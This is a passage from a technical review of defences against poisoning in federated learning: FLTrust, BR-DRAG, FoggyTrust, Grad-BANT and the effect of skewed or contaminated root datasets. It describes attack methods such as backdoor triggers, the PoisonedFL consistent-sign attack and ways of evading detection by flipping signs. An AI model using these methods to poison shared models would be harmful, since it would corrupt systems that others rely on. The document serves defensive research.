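All of these scores share the weakness seen earlier with the backdoored digit classifier. They depend only on how a model behaves on the server's examples, and clean examples do not carry the trigger. The guarantee from Kritharakis and colleagues does not rule out backdoors either, since a backdoored model can have a low average loss on normal inputs.

In the FLTrust results that Gong presents for CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean produced a model with an error rate of 0.17 under a backdoor attack and 0.20 without one. For the median, the error rate was 0.19 with or without the attack. The backdoor worked on 96% of targeted inputs in both attacked models, but a loss check would not have flagged either. It would have caught the attack on plain averaging, where the error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.69.

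Those results are for finished models, whereas Zeno scores individual updates, which gives it some protection. Attackers often enlarge a backdoor update so that it survives averaging. An update 20 times as long incurs a penalty 400 times as large, and it may also reduce ordinary accuracy when the server tests it at full size. But an attacker can send updates of normal size over many rounds, or from several clients, and train them on clean data as well as on the backdoor. Such updates could even score better than those of an honest client with unusual data. The tests of Zeno, FedVal, FedGreed and Fang and colleagues' rules do not show how well this would work, because none of them used a trigger.

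The defender can add suspicious inputs to the validation set. This works if the defender can guess the attacker's goal, as with the mislabelled horses, but an attacker can choose from a practically unlimited number of triggers. Even if the trigger is a natural feature and one of the server's 1,000 examples contains it, a single wrong answer changes the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for random variation unless the server knows which examples to examine separately.

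The server could also search for a trigger, meaning a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer on almost any clean image. This search needs the clean images only as backgrounds, but it has to cover the kind of trigger the attacker used. Other defences have clients test the model on their own data, which might include the affected inputs. Another option is to examine the update itself as well as its effect on the loss. FLTrust, which scores updates by their direction and limits their length, reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

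## FLTrust and the update trained on a root dataset

FLTrust uses the server's examples for training instead of testing. Later defences such as BR-DRAG, described below, build on the same idea.

### How FLTrust combines updates

In each round, the server

1. sends the current model to the clients, which train it on their own data and return updates *g_i*,
2. trains the same model on the root dataset to get the reference update *g₀*,
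3. gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative,
4. rescales every update to the length of the reference, and
5. applies the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

In symbols, with *c_i* for the cosine,

*c_i* = ⟨*g_i*, *g₀*⟩ / (‖*g_i*‖ ‖*g₀*‖)  and  *TS_i* = max(0, *c_i*)

*g* = Σ *TS_i* · (‖*g₀*‖ / ‖*g_i*‖) · *g_i* / Σ *TS_i*

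The cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The trust score counters attackers that reverse their updates, and the rescaling counters those that enlarge them. A client's weight doesn't depend on how many examples it holds, so claiming more data doesn't increase it.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference is (1, 0). Two honest and two malicious clients send these updates:

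| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Malicious | (10, −99.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.995) |

The scores add up to 1.5, and the weighted average is about (0.67, −0.07). The honest clients alone would have averaged (0.7, −0.1), while a plain average of all four is about (0.35, −24.9).

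Every update that counts has a positive cosine with the reference, so the combined update can never point against it. Attackers can still push the model in a direction nearly perpendicular to the reference, as the last client in the table does. Because the server divides by the total score, low scores for all clients don't shrink the combined update. If that last client were the only one, the server would apply its update at the full length of the reference, despite its score of 0.1.

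### Results with a representative root dataset

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 root examples drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples, so the root dataset was clean and representative. They used 100 clients for most datasets and 30 or 40 for the two smallest, and 20% of the clients were malicious. The table compares FLTrust with the median. "Worst attack" is the highest error rate under four untargeted attacks: false labels, one attack designed against Krum, one against the trimmed mean, and one against FLTrust.

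| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Median, worst attack | Backdoor success against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly split | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0% |
| Digits, unevenly split | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Clothing images | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Phone sensor data | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1% |
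| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 3% |

FLTrust's error rate under attack was at most 0.04 above that of plain averaging without an attack. Training on the 100 root digits alone gave an error rate of 0.21, so the clients did contribute. In tests with 50 to 500 root digits, 100 were enough and more helped only slightly.

FLTrust also worked when most clients were malicious. On the unevenly split digits, it withstood the existing untargeted attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious, and the backdoor attack with up to 95%. Cao and colleagues report lower limits under the attack designed for FLTrust, between 40% and 60% depending on the dataset, and sometimes a little more.

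### How strong was the attack designed for FLTrust?

In this attack, the malicious clients know the reference, every honest update and every trust score. They search for updates that move the combined update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken.

Attackers can still influence the model under this rule. An update at an angle θ to the reference gets a weight proportional to cos θ, and its component perpendicular to the reference is proportional to sin θ. The product of the two is largest at 45 degrees, where the trust score is 0.71. An honest client with noisy or unusual data may well score lower. If honest clients score 0.4 and a fifth of the clients are attackers at 45 degrees, the attackers get 31% of the weight.

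In the experiments, though, FLTrust's error rate on all six datasets was the same under this attack as under the one designed for the trimmed mean, to two decimal places. Cao and colleagues started their search from that older attack, so they apparently found no meaningful improvement on it.

There may have been little to find, but the search was also quite weak. It adjusted each malicious update in 100 steps, each in a random direction, in a space with one dimension per model parameter, which means more than 100,000 dimensions for the digit classifier. Cao and colleagues chose settings at which they thought the search had converged, but such a search can stall far from the best attack. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

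### What each part of the rule contributes

Cao and colleagues also removed or changed parts of FLTrust, using the unevenly split digits:

| Variant | No attack | Worst of the four untargeted attacks | Error rate under the backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Negative scores allowed | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
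| Reference included in the average | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The four-client example shows why negative scores are harmful. A score of −1 reverses the update (−10, 0), but it also reduces the sum of the scores from 1.5 to 0.5. The combined update becomes (4.02, −0.20), six times as long as before. A second client sending (−10, 0) would make the sum negative and reverse the result to (−6.02, 0.20). Honest clients with unusual data can also have negative cosines, which may be why this variant did badly even without an attack.

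Rescaling mattered mainly against the backdoor attack, in which attackers multiply their updates by the number of clients. Cao and colleagues also defend lengthening short updates, arguing that these are more likely to be honest. The evidence for lengthening them is thin, because leaving short updates alone changed the error rate by at most 0.01.

The last variant counts the reference as one more update with a trust score of 1. Cao and colleagues attribute its poorer results to the small size of the root dataset. A small dataset could explain an error rate of 0.07 without an attack, but not 0.94 under the attack designed for FLTrust. Adding an update in a clean direction should make the attack harder, as it does in the four-client example.

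### The theorem

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the trained model *w_t* and the best model *w**, for any number of malicious clients. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature μ, and that its curvature is at most *L*. They also assume that the root dataset and every client's data are independent samples from one distribution. With step size α and probability at least 1 − δ,

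‖*w_t* − *w**‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^*t* ‖*w₀* − *w**‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/4*L*²) + 24αΔ₂ + 2α*L*

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/*n₀*) √(*d* log 6 + log(3/δ))

Here *n₀* is the number of root examples, *d* is the number of parameters, σ₁ measures the noise in the gradient from one example, and Δ₂ is a similar noise term. If 1 − ρ is below 1, the first part of the bound shrinks to zero, leaving only 12αΔ₁/ρ.

None of the six experiments meets these assumptions. Clients' data differ in five of them, and the sixth trains a neural network, whose loss is not convex.

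The remaining error would also be large. Δ₁ grows with the square root of *d*/*n₀*, so with 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples it is about 60 times σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take roughly 360,000 root examples, six times the size of the whole digit training set. The experiments succeeded with 100 root examples, so the theorem does not explain why FLTrust works.

A more basic problem is that 1 − ρ can't be below 1. In the proof, α is μ/(2*L*²), which makes the last term μ/*L*, and √(1 − μ²/(4*L*²)) + μ/*L* is greater than 1 for any μ between 0 and *L*. If μ is a tenth of *L*, the sum is about 1.1 even without the noise term, and the first part of the bound grows more than 12,000-fold in 100 rounds.

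The claim is false when every client is malicious, so a better proof would not help. Let the loss be ‖*w*‖²/2, with its minimum at the origin, and suppose the reference update always points straight at the origin. Every client sends the same update, at almost a right angle to the reference. The clients' scores are tiny but positive, and dividing by their total restores the combined update to full length. With a step size of 0.1, each round moves the model sideways by a tenth of its distance from the origin and leaves it about 0.5% farther away, so the distance doubles after about 140 rounds.

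Even if the bound were correct, it could not show what honest clients add, because it would hold without any honest clients and their data do not appear in it. Only experiments provide evidence that honest clients help.

### A root dataset kept from earlier training

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tests FLTrust in a setting where the root dataset takes almost no effort to obtain. A developer first trains a sketch classifier centrally and keeps 1,000 of the images as the root dataset. Ten clients then train only the model's last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, for 50 rounds. The malicious clients add a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and label them as doughnuts.

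| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded a malicious client, because most of the malicious clients' data were clean and their updates still broadly agreed with the reference. Trust scores averaged about 0.4 for honest clients and about 0.2 for malicious ones. Backdoor success fell by much more than the attackers' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the rescaling. With five malicious clients, the success rate still rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so FLTrust may have delayed the backdoor instead of stopping it.

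With ten malicious clients, the defence did almost nothing. Every client's score was low, but halving all the scores leaves a weighted average unchanged.

The same pattern appeared when malicious clients labelled every circle as a doughnut. With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the share of misclassified circles from 12.6% to 0.8%, but with ten the share remained at 97.8%. Five malicious clients had no effect even under plain averaging. They held only 21% of the circles, compared with 64% for the three. The number of malicious clients is therefore a poor guide to how hard a test is.

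The results do not show that FLTrust preserved useful contributions from honest clients. The model classified 97.66% of the test images correctly before the clients trained it, and 97.64% after 50 rounds of plain averaging without an attack. A server that ignored all the clients would have matched FLTrust's accuracy and had a lower backdoor success rate. Perifanis and Pavlidis also note that they ran each test once, that the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust, and that the root dataset came from the same source as the test images.

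### BR-DRAG: correcting updates instead of discarding them

FLTrust ignores any update more than 90 degrees from the reference, including honest updates from clients with unusual data. BR-DRAG, which *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* introduced in January 2026, pulls such updates towards the reference instead. It replaces each update with

*v_i* = (1 − λ_*i*) · (‖*g₀*‖ / ‖*g_i*‖) · *g_i* + λ_*i* · *g₀*,  where λ_*i* = *c* (1 − *c_i*)

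and takes a plain average. The constant *c* was 0.5 in the experiments, so an update at a right angle to the reference becomes an equal mixture of the two, and an exactly opposite one becomes the reference itself.

In the four-client example, BR-DRAG produces about (0.75, −0.16). It moves farther along the reference than FLTrust, but the malicious sideways push also has more effect because every client has the same weight. The reference makes up 44% of the mixture, so BR-DRAG depends on the server's data much more directly than FLTrust, which uses the reference only to set weights and lengths.

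This may be why BR-DRAG uses a larger root dataset. The BR-DRAG paper describes its 3,000 examples as a typical size and cites FLTrust, which used 100. With 40 clients sharing the CIFAR-10 images, the server held at least twice as much data as the average client. The comparison did not include a model trained only on those 3,000 images, so the results do not show how much of BR-DRAG's accuracy came from the clients.

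With 30% of clients reversing their updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of unevenness in the clients' data. It also kept learning with 60% malicious clients. But the formula given for the FLTrust baseline differs from the published rule. The formula keeps the length of each client's update and replaces its direction with that of the reference, whereas FLTrust keeps the direction and replaces the length. If the code followed the formula, the baseline learned nothing from the directions of the clients' updates.

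In another experiment, accuracy fell when FLTrust's trust scores were put into BR-DRAG. That version rescales the updates correctly but divides by the number of clients instead of the total score. In the four-client example, this shortens the step along the reference from 0.67 to 0.25, so slower learning could explain at least part of the drop.

BR-DRAG's accuracy fell when the root dataset was smaller, contained corrupted images or lacked three classes. But it reportedly did about as well with 5% corruption as FLTrust did with clean data, and better without the three classes than FLTrust did with every class. Both comparisons depend on the same questionable baseline.

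The method also has a convergence theorem that does not require a convex loss, but the theorem restricts *c* according to the share of malicious clients and the average cosine of their updates, neither of which the server knows. It also requires smaller steps as the malicious share grows, and no step size satisfies it when every client is malicious.

### An attack that repeats one direction

The strongest reported evidence against FLTrust comes from PoisonedFL, an attack that Xie, Fang and Gong present in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024). Fang and Gong also helped develop FLTrust.

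Earlier attacks, including the one designed for FLTrust, choose the most damaging updates for each round separately. Xie, Fang and Gong found that such attacks partly undo their own effect. In a test with the trimmed mean, for much of the training, an attack of this type reversed its push on more than 40% of the parameters from one round to the next. A thousand pushes of equal length add up to 1,000 times the length of one if they share a direction, but only about 32 times if their directions are unrelated.

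PoisonedFL therefore decides at random, once and for all, whether to raise or lower each parameter. In every round, the malicious clients

1. estimate from the last change in the shared model how strongly honest clients are changing each parameter,
2. send changes of similar relative size, but with the signs chosen at the start, and
3. check whether the model has moved their way over the last 50 rounds, and if not, send shorter updates.

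The attackers can run this check using only the model that the server sends to every client. If the attack had no effect, about half the parameters would have moved in the chosen direction by chance. With 100,000 parameters, the attackers treat a share above about 50.4% as a sign of success.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested the attack on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, including FLTrust. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. The attackers saw no honest data or updates and did not know which defence the server used. The error rate rose by at least 15.84 percentage points in all 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule, so FLTrust failed on all five datasets. In Cao and colleagues' tests, where attackers made up a larger share of clients and knew far more, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error rate by more than 3 points.

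It is not obvious why the attack works so well against FLTrust. Rescaling removes the effect of an update's length, so only its direction can matter. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the reference, with a typical cosine of about 0.003 if the parameters change by similar amounts. The malicious clients should therefore get very little weight, and none when the cosine is negative. Once they have moved the model far enough to harm it, the reference should also start to oppose their direction. The attack may succeed because honest clients' scores are also very low, for instance late in training, when noise dominates their updates. Dividing by the total score would then magnify the attackers' share.

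A server with a root dataset would at least notice this attack, because even 100 clean examples are usually enough to reveal a rise of 16 points in the error rate. The server could then stop training or return to an earlier model, which would limit the damage but not produce a good model. Looking for clients that always push in the same direction is less promising. Xie, Fang and Gong found that attackers could evade this check by flipping a few signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

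### How demanding the tests were

*Decoding FL Defenses* reviews the experiments behind 50 published defences and identifies six common weaknesses:

- easy datasets, with about 30% of the papers using only the MNIST handwritten digits
- clients that all hold similar data (about half)
- slow training algorithms (about 40%)
- few tests at the scale of many thousands of devices (24% included one)
- simple attacks (about 40%)
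- results only for the average client (all but 4%)

The review did not retest FLTrust, but its results for another defence, the trimmed mean, show how much the choice of dataset can matter. When 20% of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

Cao and colleagues tested their defence better than many on this list did. They used six datasets, mostly with uneven data, and designed an attack against their own defence. They tested the variants and the size of the root dataset only on digits, but defending a model trained on these digits was not easy, since one of the attacks raised the error rate of median aggregation to 0.90.

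The way the FLTrust experiments divided the data is a bigger concern. They put clients into groups, gave each group extra examples of one class, and spread the data evenly within the group, so every client had many others with similar data. *Decoding FL Defenses* compares this with a method that also varies the mix and amount of data from client to client. Under attack, with clothing images distributed very unevenly across clients, the trimmed mean reached 75% accuracy with the grouped data and 59% with the more varied data. FLTrust might also lose accuracy, because clients with more unusual data would send updates less similar to the server's and get lower trust scores.

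Scale affects which attacks matter. In a federation of about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, 20% would mean 60,000 malicious clients. With less than 2% malicious, the attack used in the review had no effect even on plain averaging. A defence that survives a malicious majority may be unnecessary if every client is a real device that someone has to compromise. Xie, Fang and Gong assume instead that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop, which makes it easy to create many malicious clients unless the server can verify that its clients are real.

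The FLTrust results above don't include accuracy for individual clients. The review measured this for the trimmed mean on handwriting from real users and found that it varied widely between clients. The omission matters especially for FLTrust, because an honest client whose update is more than 90 degrees from the reference has no influence, and if there are few such clients, the average error rate hardly changes. Cao and colleagues did test root datasets dominated by a single class, and FLTrust failed when the imbalance was severe.

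## When the root dataset is skewed

A root dataset can be free of poisoning and still give the server a misleading reference. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a fixed share of the 100 root examples from one class and the rest at random from the other classes. They call this share the bias probability. With ten equally common classes, a bias probability of 0.1 means no skew, and 1.0 means every example comes from one class. As in their main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious.

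### Where FLTrust breaks

Each cell below gives FLTrust's error rate without an attack, followed by its highest error rate under the four untargeted attacks. On the ten-class datasets, a model that gives the same answer to every image has an error rate of about 0.90.

| Dataset | No skew | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly split | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
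| Digits, unevenly split | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Clothing images | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Phone sensor data | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

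FLTrust tolerated a bias probability of 0.4 on all six datasets, but by 0.8 it failed under attack on all of them. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate under the attack designed against it was 0.20 without skew, 0.27 at 0.4, 0.68 at 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8.

On CIFAR-10 with a bias probability of 0.8, a developer would notice the problem because the model was useless even without an attack. On most of the other datasets, the skew was hard to notice without an attack. With evenly split digits and a bias probability of 0.6, the error rate without an attack was 0.05, only 0.01 higher than with no skew, but the attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.89.

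A trial run with a weak attack may not expose the skew either. On the clothing images at a bias probability of 0.8, the error rate was 14% under the false-label attack and 90% under each of the other three untargeted attacks. The backdoor attack is also a poor test. Its success rate never exceeded 6% at bias probabilities up to 0.8, even on CIFAR-10 at 0.8, where the model misclassified 90% of ordinary images.

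The experiment does not separate skew from a shortage of examples. At a bias probability of 0.8, the nine other digits share 20 examples, or about two each. Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset's size only when it was not skewed, so it is unclear whether 1,000 examples with the same bias would have worked better.

Surprisingly, FLTrust broke earlier when the digits were split evenly among the clients. This may be because some honest clients in the uneven split held many examples of the class that dominated the root dataset, so their updates still matched the reference.

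### What a turned reference does to the weights

The four-client example from the previous section, where the reference was (1, 0), shows how skew helps an attacker. Suppose a skewed root dataset changes the reference to (0, −1) while the clients send the same updates.

| Client | Update | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0, −1) | Share of weight with (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
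| Honest | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious | (10, −99.5) | 0.1 | 0.995 | 55% |

One honest client now has no influence, and the subtler attacker has the most. The combined update is about (0.32, −0.91), compared with (0.7, −0.1) for the average of the honest clients. Even if the reference turns by only 45 degrees, the attacker's share of the weight rises from 7% to 41%.

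The example also shows why the skew may go unnoticed. A combined update can be judged by how far it moves the model in the direction of the honest average. Without the malicious clients, that distance is 0.71 with either reference. With them, it is 0.68 with the original reference and 0.45 with the skewed one. The exact tie at 0.71 is a coincidence, but if honest updates all point in a roughly useful direction, the server's weighting matters little until malicious updates arrive and the model depends on the weights for protection.

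Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, include this kind of mismatch in a convergence theorem. Their method, Grad-BANT, scores each client by how well its gradient agrees with one computed on trusted data, minus a penalty for length. Let ∇*f* be the gradient of the honest clients' average loss and ∇*f₀* the gradient on the trusted data. The theorem assumes that at every point

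‖∇*f₀* − ∇*f*‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ ‖∇*f*‖²,  with η₁ < 1

The η₁ part of the mismatch shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, so it does limited harm. The η₀ part does not shrink, and if clients send uncompressed gradients, it adds 2η₀/(1 − η₁) to the bound on the average squared gradient, however long training lasts.

The one-parameter example used earlier for Zeno fits this pattern. The true loss is lowest at 0, but the server's examples are centred on 2, so the two gradients always differ by 2. This makes η₀ equal to 4 and η₁ equal to 0, and the bound allows an average squared gradient of 8. A method that follows the server's examples would stop near 2, where the squared gradient of the true loss is 4.

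### The same test with 100 classes

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) repeated the bias experiment on Purchase, a dataset of customers' buying patterns in 100 classes. They used their own attack, in which each malicious client works alone and doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. As before, 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack | Points lost under attack | Accuracy under attack |
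|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 0.9 | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

Here the skew reduced accuracy even without an attack, so a developer could have detected it, but only with a test set more representative than the root dataset.

Mouri and colleagues found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences they compared and recommend it when the server can collect a small trusted dataset. They used a bias probability of 0.1 in all their other tests of FLTrust, so the recommendation does not cover servers with badly skewed data.

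They describe a bias probability of 0.1 as giving each class an equal number of examples. That is true for ten classes, but with 100 classes an equal share is 0.01, so even in the first row of the table one class has ten times its equal share. Their root dataset had 100 examples. At a bias probability of 0.9, only ten came from the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes were missing.

On Purchase, FLTrust still reached 43.1% accuracy under attack, when guessing would give about 1%. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed at a bias probability of 0.8 even without an attack. The clients in the Purchase test held similar data, which may have helped. A bias probability that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

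### Missing classes and changed appearance

The simplest kind of skew is too many examples of one class, but a server's data may have several faults at once. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, the server's data were mismatched and scarce, and possibly also incomplete or partly mislabelled. Testing with several faults together is realistic, but it can't show which fault matters most.

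Shestakov and colleagues tested some of these faults separately. They trained Grad-BANT on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which trained on false labels, and gave the server 1,500 trusted images. The clients' images were a representative mix throughout.

| Trusted images | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Greyscale | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Strongly distorted | 76.1% | 76.1% |
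| Only five of the ten classes | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| Only two of the ten classes | 16.0% | 10.2% |

Greyscale images had little effect, while strongly distorted ones nearly tripled the rounds needed to reach 60% accuracy. Shestakov and colleagues conclude that the trusted set must cover every class. Their result for two classes supports this, but the result for five is less clear because accuracy can also fall late in training without any skew. With a representative set of 1,000 images, accuracy peaked at 83.9% and ended at 62.2%. They ran these tests only under attack, so the results do not show whether missing classes would do harm without one.

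*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* tests BR-DRAG with three classes missing from the server's root dataset. The text says the test used CIFAR-100, but the figure caption says CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the server lacked 3% or 30% of the classes and how severe the test was.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A root dataset can contain every class and still leave out a group of people. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns from English speakers across the United States. People in Wisconsin may write much like one another but differently from people in Alabama. If the server's examples come mainly from one of these states, FLTrust may give low scores to honest clients in the other.

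Even a perfectly representative sample may not prevent this. Suppose there are two groups of clients, and their updates have equal length but are at right angles to each other. The smaller group makes up a share *p* of the clients and a share *r* of the root dataset, and the reference mixes the two groups' updates in the same proportions as the root dataset. Under FLTrust, the smaller group's share of the weight is then

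*p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

If the group makes up 10% of both the clients and the root dataset, it gets 1.2% of the weight. Each of its clients scores low because the reference mostly reflects the other group. If the root dataset leaves the group out, the group gets no weight. In this simple case, the group gets its full 10% only if it makes up half of the root dataset. So a representative root dataset may be the wrong goal when some groups are small. FedVal's balanced validation set differed from the clients' data in a similar way.

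These honest clients have a trust score of 0.11, about the same as the subtler attacker in the original four-client example, so the server can't distinguish them from that attacker by score alone.

None of the experiments in this section measures how much accuracy such groups lose, because they report only overall results. Rassou and Gonzalez came closest to a realistic test. They trained a model to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the semi-desert of the Karoo, the savanna of Kruger and the grassland of the Serengeti. Each location had ten clients, and 6 of the 30 clients were malicious.

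The attack designed for the trimmed mean reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0%. Plain averaging was the most accurate of the methods Rassou and Gonzalez compared, both without an attack and under the two attacks they tried. They point out that weather, daylight and camera position vary a lot even within one place, which makes any reference less reliable. The attacks evidently did little harm to plain averaging, so the test is better evidence of the accuracy lost by using trust scores than of their benefits.

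### Data that change after collection

A root dataset can also become skewed because the clients' data change, as when keyboard users pick up new words or new kinds of users join. FLTrust would then be slowest to learn what had changed. In the two-group example, if the smaller group grows from 10% to 30% of the clients while the root dataset stays the same, its share of the weight rises only from 1.2% to 4.5%. A new group whose updates are at right angles to the old reference gets no weight.

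This is calculated from FLTrust's formula, not measured. No experiment in this section changes the clients' data after the server collects its own, so none shows how quickly a root dataset goes out of date.

### Why the server often cannot check

Cao and colleagues could set the bias probability because they had all the clients' data, which a real server does not have. Suppose 60% of the clients send updates in one direction, 40% send them in another, and the reference points the same way as the 40%. The root dataset may be sound and the majority malicious, or every client may be honest and the root dataset may lack the majority's kind of data. The server receives the same updates in both cases. A learner without verified data faces the same ambiguity, and a trusted set resolves it only if the server already has good reason to think the set is representative.

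The condition in the theorem from Shestakov and colleagues has the same problem. It compares the trusted gradient with the average gradient of the honest clients. To measure the mismatch, the server would have to know which clients are honest, which is what it needed the trusted data to find out.

Testing the model on more data from the same source doesn't reveal the skew, because those data share it. If 90% of the server's test examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class appears to be 90% accurate. The server could ask clients how many examples of each class they hold, but this reveals something about their data, and malicious clients can lie. Even accurate counts would not show a difference in dialect or lighting between their data and the server's.

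Having someone else hold the root dataset does not help either. *FL-OA* discusses an earlier design in which an outside auditor keeps it, and points out that the auditor's data would in practice still differ from the clients'.

Low trust scores for most clients are a useful warning that the root dataset may be skewed, but an attack or noisy updates late in training can also cause them.

### Remedies and their costs

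One remedy is to use several reference updates. In FoggyTrust, the method that Rassou and Gonzalez propose, each group of similar clients has its own intermediate server with its own root dataset. That server runs FLTrust within the group, and a central server combines the groups' results, in the basic version by plain averaging. Rassou and Gonzalez tested it with 100 clients in ten groups, and each group's root dataset had the same mix of classes as its clients. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

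| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| False labels | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |

The gains under the last two attacks are large, but FoggyTrust had ten root datasets of 100 examples each, while FLTrust had one. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples of handwritten digits among the ten groups, FoggyTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, compared with 95.2% for FLTrust with a single set of 100. So the benefit may depend on collecting much more trusted data. The FLTrust baseline was also weak. Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce its published attack-free accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10.

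Separate references also require the server to know which group each client belongs to. The experiment grouped clients by their most common class, which a real server would not see. The server might be able to group clients by location instead, but attackers could then gather in one group. If all 10 clients in a group were attackers, FLTrust would give them the group's entire weight, and they would control a tenth of the final average. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that small groups also explain the weaker result against false labels, since a few wrong scores matter more among 10 clients than among 100.

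The server could avoid assigning clients to groups by comparing each client with every reference and keeping that client's best score. In the four-client example with both (1, 0) and (0, −1) as references, the excluded honest client gets its score of 0.8 back. But the subtler attacker keeps its score of 0.995 and still has the largest weight, 38%. Each added reference gives attackers another direction in which they can score well.

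A softer rule such as BR-DRAG's, which turns updates towards the reference, works poorly if the reference is wrong. With (0, −1) as the reference, BR-DRAG changes the excluded honest client's update from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.16, −0.68), which includes the client again but keeps little of what it learned. The combined update for all four clients is about (0.07, −0.75), which makes even less progress in the direction of the honest average than FLTrust's.

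If the server knows how common each class should be, it can reweight its examples when it computes the reference. This gives underrepresented classes more influence, but it makes the reference noisier because it relies more on their few examples. If 80 of 100 examples come from one class and 20 from the other nine, giving every class equal weight makes the reference about as noisy as one computed from a balanced sample of 25. Reweighting also cannot make up for a class or group that is missing.

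When most clients get low scores, the server could also rely less on the root dataset and more on how well the clients agree with each other. This would protect honest clients from a skewed reference. But a malicious majority could cause the same low scores and then benefit from the switch, so the server would again have to assume that most clients are honest.

Refreshing the root dataset is the most direct way to handle drift, and new examples can also fill gaps that reweighting cannot. This requires someone to keep collecting and labelling data, often without knowing which groups are missing. The most up-to-date examples would come from the clients, but taking them would undermine the clients' privacy and give attackers a way to put poisoned examples into the trusted set.

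## When the trusted set is partly poisoned

A trusted set can be representative and still contain a few poisoned examples. The clearest evidence of the effect comes from Zeng and colleagues, who contaminated the trusted sets of five defences for centrally held training data. They contaminated four of the sets with BadNets, an attack that puts a small fixed pattern on some training images and changes their labels to the attacker's target class, and the fifth with random label errors.

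### Five defences with contaminated base sets

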